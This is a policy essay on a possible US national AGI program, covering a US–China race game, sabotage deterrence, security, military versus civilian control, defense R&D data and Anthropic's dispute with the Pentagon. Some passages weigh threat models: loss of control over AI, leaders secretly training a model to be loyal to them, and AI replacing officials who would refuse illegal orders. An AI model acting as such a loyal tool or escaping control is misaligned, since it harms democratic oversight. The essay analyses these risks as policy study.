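Adam Thierer had argued against all such plans in June, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalization, or outright ownership, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes, and rejects both. He argues that companies discover what works by competing, whereas under government ownership, officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He would deal with the risks through broad taxes or general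 regulation.

The history of AI partly supports Thierer, because the Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing programs both funded methods that lost out to others. His argument is weaker against a minority stake, because the government could hold shares in every leading company and still let them compete. But the government would then profit from companies it regulates, and might be reluctant to stop a dangerous but profitable project.

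Whether a government owns AI companies is also a separate choice from whether it runs a crash program. Ackerman wants to take AI away from its owners, and a government that agreed with him might nationalize the companies to slow them down.

### The race as a two-country game

Whether a program would provoke China depends on what China would do without it. Suppose, as a simple game, that the United States and China each decide whether to launch a crash program or wait. A country that launches alone gains a lead worth 10 points, and the other loses 10. If both launch, each has an even chance of gaining the lead. If neither does, both get 0. A disaster, such as a war or the loss of control over AI, cancels any lead, and each country loses 100 points. A disaster is more likely when both launch, because both are in a hurry.

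If one program has a 5% chance of ending in disaster, the country that launches alone can expect

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5,

and the country that waits can expect 0.95 × (−10) − 0.05 × 100 = −14.5. The table gives the American result first in each pair. All the numbers are invented, and the two cases differ only in the risk of disaster.

| United States | China | Lower risk (5% with one program, 10% with two) | Higher risk (10% with one, 15% with two) |
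|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Launches | Waits | 4.5, −14.5 | −1, −19 |
| Waits | Launches | −14.5, 4.5 | −19, −1 |
| Launches | Launches | −10, −10 | −15, −15 |

At the lower risk, China does better by launching, whether or not the United States does. It gets 4.5 instead of 0 if the United States waits, and −10 instead of −14.5 if the United States launches. An American program would not provoke a Chinese one, because China would launch anyway. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries launch although both would be better off if neither did.

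At the higher risk, China prefers to wait as long as the United States waits, because it would lose a point by launching alone. But if the United States launches, China loses less by joining the race (−15) than by staying out (−19), so in this case the American program does provoke a Chinese one. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because both countries would choose to wait if each could trust the other to do the same.

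That trust would have to be strong. If China thinks the United States will wait with probability *r*, it can expect a payoff of −19(1 − *r*) from waiting and −*r* − 15(1 − *r*) from launching. Waiting is better only if *r* is above 0.8. A Chinese government that was 70% sure the United States would wait would still launch, even though it would prefer no race.

An American launch could also discourage China. Suppose the risk rises from 5% with one program to 20% with two. China would launch if the United States waited, but if the United States had already launched, joining in would give China −20 and staying out only −14.5. A shortage of chips could have a similar effect. If China had only a 20% chance of winning in the higher-risk case, racing would be worth

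0.85 × (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10) − 0.15 × 100 = −20.1,

slightly worse than the −19 from staying out. But −19 is still a terrible result, so China would have good reason to look for a third option, such as sabotage.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base their main objection to an AGI Manhattan Project on that third option. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain permanent dominance, and that a threatened state could use cyberattacks to ruin the rival's training run or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centers. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and want the United States to rely on this deterrence instead of trying to win a monopoly.

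This kind of deterrence seems less stable than nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is easy to recognize, but a training run that will lead to dominance may look like any other until it is nearly finished, and copies of a model can survive an attack on one site. Harris and Harris point out that a rival could also sabotage private companies, so the objection applies partly to any project that gets close to superintelligence, public or private.

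Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap*, another 2025 paper, that the real situation is a trust dilemma. People who want to race usually believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman say that if this is true, racing is also dangerous, because rivals would have strong reason to fight over superintelligence, its builders would have strong reason to rush, and whoever controlled it could threaten democracy at home.

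In the example above, launching alone is worthwhile only if the risk of disaster is below 10 ÷ 110, or about 9%. Real estimates fall on both sides of that figure. The Forethought researchers who compared one project with several put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, and the Anthropic researcher whom Ackerman cites puts the risk of extinction above that level. The threshold comes from invented payoffs, and neither estimate is for a single program, but the comparison shows how two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same technology.

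### Whether a rival would race anyway

Harris and Harris accept that an American national project would lead China to speed up its own work and try to disrupt the project. They also think the project would use too much electricity to hide. But they believe China is already racing about as hard as it can, so the project would change little. Their main evidence is a Chinese plan from January 2025 to put 1 trillion yuan into AI, and reports that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports to protect secrets.

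This is fairly weak evidence of a race to superintelligence. The 1 trillion yuan was a five-year plan by the state-owned Bank of China to finance AI companies, and most of what the Chinese government has said and funded since then suggests a focus on wide use of AI. The passports show that officials or managers value DeepSeek's work, but they could value it without aiming for AGI. On the public evidence, China seems not to have launched a crash program, but it might launch one in response to another country's.

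Aschenbrenner presents his government project as a prediction, but *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that an influential prediction of a race can help start one, because officials on both sides begin to see AI as a matter of national survival. Chessen and Martell also worry that the Manhattan Project comparison could set off a military race, and they would present AGI as a peaceful scientific project. A friendlier name might reassure voters in other countries, but it would probably do less to reassure Chinese planners, who would also look at who controls the model and whether the military can use it.

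The history of the atomic bomb supports both sides. The United States began its program largely out of fear of a German one. By 1942 Germany had given up on building a bomb quickly, but the Americans learned this only near the end of the war. The Soviet Union, which knew about the American work from its spies, started a small program in 1943 and made it a top priority in response to the bombing of Hiroshima.

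The strongest reply to the fear that a national program would provoke China is that Chinese leaders may think the United States has already started one. American companies already spend more than a crash program would, and at least one openly says it wants superintelligence. A national program might not change Chinese leaders' plans much if they already expect the US government to take over whatever the companies build. But if they see the companies as mainly commercial, a program that put the models under government control would be a much clearer threat. Outsiders know too little about what Chinese leaders think to say which view is more likely.

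Governments could instead negotiate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published in 2025 by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats a US national project as one of four possible futures. Barnett and Scher fear it could end in loss of control, war or permanent authoritarian rule. They would rather have governments build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and then agree to halt the most advanced work.

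Harris and Harris reply that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, because neither side could check that the other was keeping its word. They expect chips that can report or block forbidden training runs to take years to develop. Both arguments fit the trust dilemma, in which 70% confidence was not enough but reliable inspection could have been. This is a good reason to fund inspection technology early, and Harris and Harris want a national project to help develop it.

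### How centralization would affect safety

The main safety argument for a single project is that American companies would no longer have to race one another. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor, but a single project could use part of its lead to slow down. Aschenbrenner doubts that ordinary regulation could react fast enough if AI began to improve itself and the situation changed every week.

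Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives several reasons to expect a smaller benefit. Teams within one project can race each other, and regulation could slow down separate companies too. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies examine their rivals' models and publish safety research to look more responsible. Most importantly, a government that had justified a project as necessary to beat China might find it politically hard to pause at the critical moment, even with a comfortable lead. Private companies sometimes slow down, as Anthropic is doing with its next model.

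Security is the better argument for centralization. Suppose four companies each have an independent 20% chance of losing a model to thieves in a given year. The chance that at least one loses a model is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A single project would be less likely to lose its model even if much greater effort by foreign spies doubled their chance of success to 40%. Its model would probably be more advanced, though, so a theft would do more harm. Forethought concludes that centralization would more reliably keep models from small states and terrorists than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive.

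Harris and Harris found that protecting a single site is difficult. A former special forces operator told them that someone could knock out a key part of a $2 billion data center for less than $20,000, and the center's security chief estimated that repairs would take at least six months. Many of the parts come from China, and a Taiwanese company makes 70% of the small control chips found in most servers. An attacker could use such a chip to reach the rest of the machine. The specialists they consulted thought that spies could attack the links between sites if the project were spread over several. Strict vetting might also exclude many of the best researchers, a large fraction of whom, according to Harris and Harris, are Chinese nationals.

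Secrecy also makes oversight harder. Harris and Harris say that some AI companies already filter what their researchers tell the government, and that a classified project could filter what Congress and the public are told. They want protection for whistleblowers and direct contact between researchers and the project's overseers. The project would also need the power to halt if there were a serious breach, the AI seemed too hard to control, or oversight were failing. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leaders.

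Forethought worries most about concentrated power. A single project would have no American competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and no commercial reason to share its best models. Its leaders could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, or help a president stay in office illegally. Aschenbrenner argues that private control would be worse. He points out that the army could already seize power in the United States, but laws, courts and officers who would refuse illegal orders have kept it from doing so for more than two centuries. Forethought replies that a project's internal checks are only policies, which its leaders could ignore once they were powerful enough, whereas a competitor with a similar model would be a real obstacle. The safeguards Aschenbrenner cites would also be weaker here, because they depend partly on officials and soldiers refusing to cooperate, and AI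 systems could do much of their work.

Forethought's best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good, but it calls the question very uncertain and thinks a project's design matters more than the number of projects. In one of its compromises, a central project would train and test the basic models, then share slightly weaker versions with several companies to adapt and sell. In another, the companies would stay separate but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

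The government can improve security before it makes that choice. Harris and Harris recommend protecting the existing companies and data centers even without a national project, and making models harder to steal would help under every option in the table. Better security is also the step least likely to provoke China, because it protects the American lead without signaling an attempt to extend it.

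## Whether such a program would be military or civilian

Chinese planners, U.S. allies, researchers and members of Congress would all want to know whether an American AGI program was military. The word can mean that the military pays for the work, that officers command it, that the product is for military use, or that the work is secret. A program can be military in one of these senses but not the others.

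| Program | Who pays | Who commands | Purpose | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | War Department | The Army | A weapon | Secret, even from most of Congress |
| Apollo | NASA | Civilians | Exploration and prestige | Mostly public |
| DARPA's programs | Defense Department | Mostly civilian managers inside the Pentagon | Military uses, often with civilian ones | Mixed, with much published research |
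| Energy Department's weapons laboratories | Energy Department | Contractors, under a civilian agency | Nuclear weapons, and some open science | Largely secret |
| Energy Department's science laboratories | Energy Department | Contractors, under a civilian agency | Science and energy | Mostly public |
| Today's AI companies | Investors and customers, including the Pentagon | Company executives | Products for almost any use | Trade secrets, and some classified work |

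An outsider may learn little about a program from the fact that civilians run it, as the US nuclear weapons laboratories show. In 1946 Congress transferred control of the atomic bomb from the Army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, after scientists campaigned against military control. The commission then built thousands of nuclear weapons in secret, and the Energy Department later inherited its laboratories.

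The USCC's proposal gave the defense secretary a role in getting supplies for the program but left command, purpose and secrecy open.

### Why NASA became a civilian agency

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the Army, Navy and Air Force all wanted a leading role in space. President Eisenhower at first leaned toward the Defense Department, which already had the rockets, because he disliked paying for the same work twice. His science adviser, James Killian, and Vice President Richard Nixon argued for a civilian agency, and he came to agree.

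They had several reasons. Other countries would think better of an open, scientific program than of a military one, and foreign scientists could join it. A new agency would also keep the three military services from fighting over space science. And a visibly peaceful program would support the principle that satellites may pass over any country, which the United States needed for the spy satellites it was secretly developing.

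Congress agreed, and the National Aeronautics and Space Act of July 1958 divided the work by purpose. NASA got space activities in general, while the Defense Department kept weapons, military operations and national defense. The president would settle disputes between them. NASA still depended heavily on the military. Its first astronauts were all military test pilots, and they flew on converted missiles.

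Separating military from civilian work would be harder for AGI than for rockets. Missiles and Moon rockets share engines, but outsiders can tell them apart by what they carry and where they fly. The same AI model can help a chemist or plan a cyberattack. A law could still assign military and civilian uses to different agencies, but both agencies would probably be using the same model.

### The defense share of public research

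The United States spends an unusually large share of its public research money on defense. *Table 1.3.3* from Germany's research ministry (BMFTR) uses OECD data from March 2026 to list total and civilian government R&D budgets, and the difference between them is the defense R&D budget.

| Country | Defense R&D in 2024 | Share of the government's R&D budget |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $106.1 billion | 53% |
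| South Korea | $5.6 billion | 17% |
| United Kingdom (2023) | $4.0 billion | 16% |
| France | $2.2 billion | 8% |
| Germany | $4.9 billion | 8% |
| Japan | $2.8 billion | 3% |

The United States spends more than five times as much on defense research as the other five countries combined. Japan's defense share is understated because its figure leaves out research in military procurement contracts. The French and British shares used to be closer to the American one, at 40% in France in 1990 and 46% in Britain in 1981.

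Defense research is also growing faster than other public research. Defense R&D budgets in OECD countries rose 75% in a decade, nearly twice as fast as overall R&D spending, according to the OECD (2025). In March 2026, the OECD reported that government R&D budgets fell 4.1% after inflation in 2024, but defense R&D grew 1.2%, with much larger increases in the EU (11.5%) and Japan (17.9%).

For fiscal 2027, President Trump asked Congress to cut nondefense R&D by 4% and raise defense R&D by nearly 80%, according to ITIF. Applied to the 2024 amounts, those changes would raise defense's share of federal R&D to about 68%, close to its 1987 level. But MeriTalk reported in April that Pentagon research funding would decline under the same request. The two accounts may differ because only one includes the request's mandatory funds, which Congress might never approve.

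Defense agencies account for only about a fifth of the AI research that federal agencies report, a smaller share than in research generally. But the Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the potential value of recent AI contracts. The US government therefore tends to fund AI research through civilian agencies and buy AI through the Pentagon. A crash program would consist largely of engineering and purchases, so its budget would fit more naturally in the Pentagon than a research grant would.

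### Military links in the AGI surveys

Two surveys from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to list every project in the world working on AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects. Few had military connections, and most of those that did were American university groups with military funding. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) used a wider search and found 72.

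Researchers looked for military links among 72 AGI projects by searching project websites, the wider internet and the acknowledgments in recent papers. They counted a project as linked if it belonged to a military organization, took military money or worked with a military in any other way, even on something unrelated to AGI. They counted it as unlinked only if it said it did not work with militaries. By these rules, nine projects had links, two had none, and the other 61 were undetermined.

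Most of the nine projects did basic research with money from agencies such as DARPA. Two were Chinese government projects that had worked with a military medical academy. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that, on the public record, no military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes.

Nine out of 72 is a minimum, because it was unclear whether most of the other projects had military ties. The search also covered projects rather than their parent companies. Microsoft's AI research group was one of the 72 but not one of the nine, although the Pentagon had chosen Microsoft in 2019 for a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion.

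The surveys are now out of date. Most of the nine were small academic projects based on ideas that language models have overtaken, and the companies that lead today have since taken on military work. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. That summer the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Under the survey's rules, all four would now count as having military links. But they are selling general-purpose models to the military, so the conclusion that no military is visibly building AGI for itself may still hold.

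### Military-civil fusion in China

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to remove the barriers between the military and civilian sectors, so that private companies and universities can supply the armed forces and the military can share technology with civilians. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and took charge of a commission to oversee it in 2017. In recent years officials have used the phrase less in public, but they seem to have kept the aim.

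Americans disagree about how much China's military-civil fusion policy has achieved. In 2020 the State Department described it as a strategy for turning civilian technology, some of it stolen abroad, into military power. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai replied in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security that the policy was more an ambition than an accomplishment. They wrote that bureaucratic obstacles and entrenched state-owned defense companies had kept many private firms out.

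The CSET study of Chinese military contracts found that most of the AI suppliers it identified were private companies founded after 2010, not state-owned defense groups. That suggests military-civil fusion had made some progress in AI by the time of those contracts. But a count of suppliers does not show how much each one sold, and a company can sell the army a translation program without putting its research under military control.

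The disagreement is mostly about ordinary procurement. Few people on either side doubt that the Chinese government could take over a Chinese company's model if it considered the model vital to national security. Calling a Chinese AGI project civilian would therefore not reassure Washington. Chinese planners have similar reasons to doubt that an American project would be civilian, particularly after what happened to Anthropic.

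### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic tested how far a private company can limit military use of its AI. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which is based on the court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later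 his department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

Anthropic was the first American company to be designated a supply chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's note to government contractors. Hegseth applied the designation twice, under different laws. Anthropic (2026) explains in its court brief that it therefore had to bring two cases, and so far it has won one and lost the other.

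| Law behind the label | Court | Spring 2026 | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal trial court in Northern California | Judge blocked the label on March 26 | Judge ruled against the Pentagon in August |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) | Court let the label stand during the case | Court upheld the label 2–1 on September 25 |

The California judge called the first designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A Pentagon official replied that Anthropic was still a designated risk, which was correct because of the second designation (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). The Washington court then held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its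 systems posed a national security risk.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of that court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words suggest the law was meant for other kinds of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label was still in force when Morse wrote on November 20.

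The government and Anthropic each have a reasonable argument on the policy. Voters elect the government, not Anthropic, and a military cannot easily plan operations if a supplier decides which lawful orders its product may be used to carry out. But a builder may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and requiring only that uses be lawful is a weak limit when legislators have not yet dealt with what AI makes possible.

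So far Anthropic has kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. MeriTalk reported in April that contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and that other agencies could keep working with the company. The limits apply only to Claude, and the armed forces can buy from Anthropic's competitors. If every leading developer had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or do without the best models.

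Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it has many other customers, but a builder that depended on a national program for its chips and income would find refusal much harder. Merging the builders into one project would not strengthen their position, even though the Pentagon would have no competitor to turn to, because the government would control the project. Congress should therefore write any limits on an AGI program's military uses into the law that creates it, as it did in 1958 when it divided space activities between civilian and military agencies.

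### Economic returns to defense and civilian research

Civilian research has the better record of making the economy more productive, though the comparison is less clear than it first looks. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens searched the postwar R&D appropriations of five federal agencies for large changes that were unexpected and had little to do with the state of the economy. They then tracked productivity for up to 15 years after each change, using data from 1948 to 2021.

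After a change that raised the stock of government R&D by 1% through nondefense spending, business productivity ended up about 0.2% higher, mostly after eight years or more. Some of that gain came indirectly, through new public infrastructure such as universities and roads. After removing it, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated the return on nondefense R&D at 140% to 210%. The economics behind such an estimate is simple:

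return = elasticity × (output ÷ R&D capital)

When nondefense R&D capital, the accumulated value of past research, rises by 1%, output rises by roughly 0.06%, an elasticity of about 0.06. This capital has averaged 3.9% of GDP, so each extra dollar of it adds about $1.50 to yearly output (0.06 ÷ 0.039 ≈ 1.5).

The estimates for defense R&D varied too much to be conclusive. Classified work may spread slowly to other firms. Defense money goes mostly to development and product improvement by companies, while nondefense money pays for more basic research. The benefits may also take longer than 15 years to appear.

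*The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) is more favorable to defense funding. It used data on industries in OECD countries and on French firms. Because governments may favor industries that are about to grow anyway, the study isolated changes in research funding that could be predicted from defense R&D, which tends to depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's prospects. A 10% increase in government-funded R&D led companies to raise their own R&D by 5% to 6%. In an industry with $1 billion of public research and $4 billion of private research, an extra $100 million from the government would lead companies to spend another $200 million to $240 million.

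Moretti and colleagues also found that the extra private research raised productivity, and that companies in the same industry abroad did more research too. Fieldhouse and Mertens partly agree. They found that defense money at first brought in more private R&D than nondefense money did, but the increase later reversed. Their method covers benefits anywhere in the American economy but uses only a few dozen years of data from one country. Moretti and colleagues compared many industries and countries, which makes an effect easier to detect.

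Neither study supports choosing a civilian AGI program for its economic returns alone. Most of the extra nondefense money that Fieldhouse and Mertens studied went to NASA, yet Kantor and Whalley found no clear technological spillovers from the space race, so it is uncertain which part of civilian spending produces the high returns. If the advantage comes from basic research and universities, a civilian agency that spent its budget on chips and one secret training run would lose most of that advantage, and a military agency that funded universities and let them publish might do better.

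### Secrecy, steady funding, staff, allies and oversight

Any builder of AGI would keep some secrets, because a thief who copied the model would get most of what the program paid for. A civilian program could protect its model and training methods but publish its budget, safety test results and accident reports. A military program would be more likely to classify all of these, which would keep outside researchers from finding its mistakes.

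Both military and civilian R&D funding are vulnerable to cuts over a decade. In recent rounds of deficit reduction, Congress took most of the savings from defense R&D and largely spared or increased the rest, according to *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025). In the German ministry's table, American defense R&D fell 16% from 2010 to 2013, while civilian R&D fell only 1%. Civilian programs have had large cuts too, and NASA's budget fell steeply around the time of the first Moon landing. For now, a program would be safer at the Pentagon, because defense R&D grew by 27% from 2022 to 2024 while civilian R&D shrank by 10%, and the president's latest requests favor defense.

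Military control would probably make recruitment harder. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video, and Google did not renew the contract. Employees have less power over such decisions today, since every large competitor also sells to the Pentagon, but the best researchers can still leave. Any secret program, even a civilian one, would also need strict vetting that might exclude many foreign researchers, so secrecy would affect their recruitment more than military control would.

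European scientists could join a civilian program more easily than a military one. The EU restricted the Human Brain Project's funding to civilian purposes, which is why it was one of the two AGI projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues could confirm had no military links. Close allies such as Britain might prefer a military program, because they already share secrets with the Pentagon. But civilian control does not guarantee cooperation with allies. The 1946 law that gave a civilian agency control of the atomic bomb also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

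Oversight is the best reason to prefer a civilian program. Newspapers, universities and any member of Congress could examine NASA's budget and accidents, while only a few committees see the details of classified military work. Courts also tend to defer to the executive on national security, as the appeals court did in Anthropic's case. A civilian agency with a secret budget would lose much of this advantage. Its main remaining protection would be that its staff were outside the military chain of command, which would matter if a president wanted to use AGI against opponents at home.

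### The likeliest form

A new American program would most likely have civilian managers and military customers, and keep its central work secret. Companies would do the work under contract. The Energy Department would probably supervise them, as Harris and Harris expect, since it already runs the Genesis Mission. The Pentagon would probably pay for much of the program and expect to use the results. Such a program would resemble the Atomic Energy Commission more than NASA or the Manhattan Project.

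The main alternative is a program inside the Pentagon, using computers it might buy with the $46 billion it wants for a "sovereign AI arsenal". This seems less likely than the mixed form, because the Pentagon has little experience training frontier models and can already buy them.

A war with China over Taiwan would change this judgment most. The government would then want military results quickly, and people who now object to working for the Pentagon might volunteer, as physicists did in the 1940s. Proof that AI works as a weapon could have the same effect in peacetime. If an AI system disabled a country's air defenses or found its submarines, few presidents would leave the next version in a civilian program. That proof may come first in cyberwarfare, where OpenAI already rates the capability of one of its models as critical.

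Other events would push the program toward civilian control. An agreement with China that allowed inspections would be much easier to apply to an open laboratory than to a military base. A serious accident in a classified project might persuade Congress to take AGI away from the armed forces. A victory for Anthropic in the full appeals court would have a smaller effect, because companies could set conditions with less fear of punishment but the Pentagon could still refuse to buy from them.
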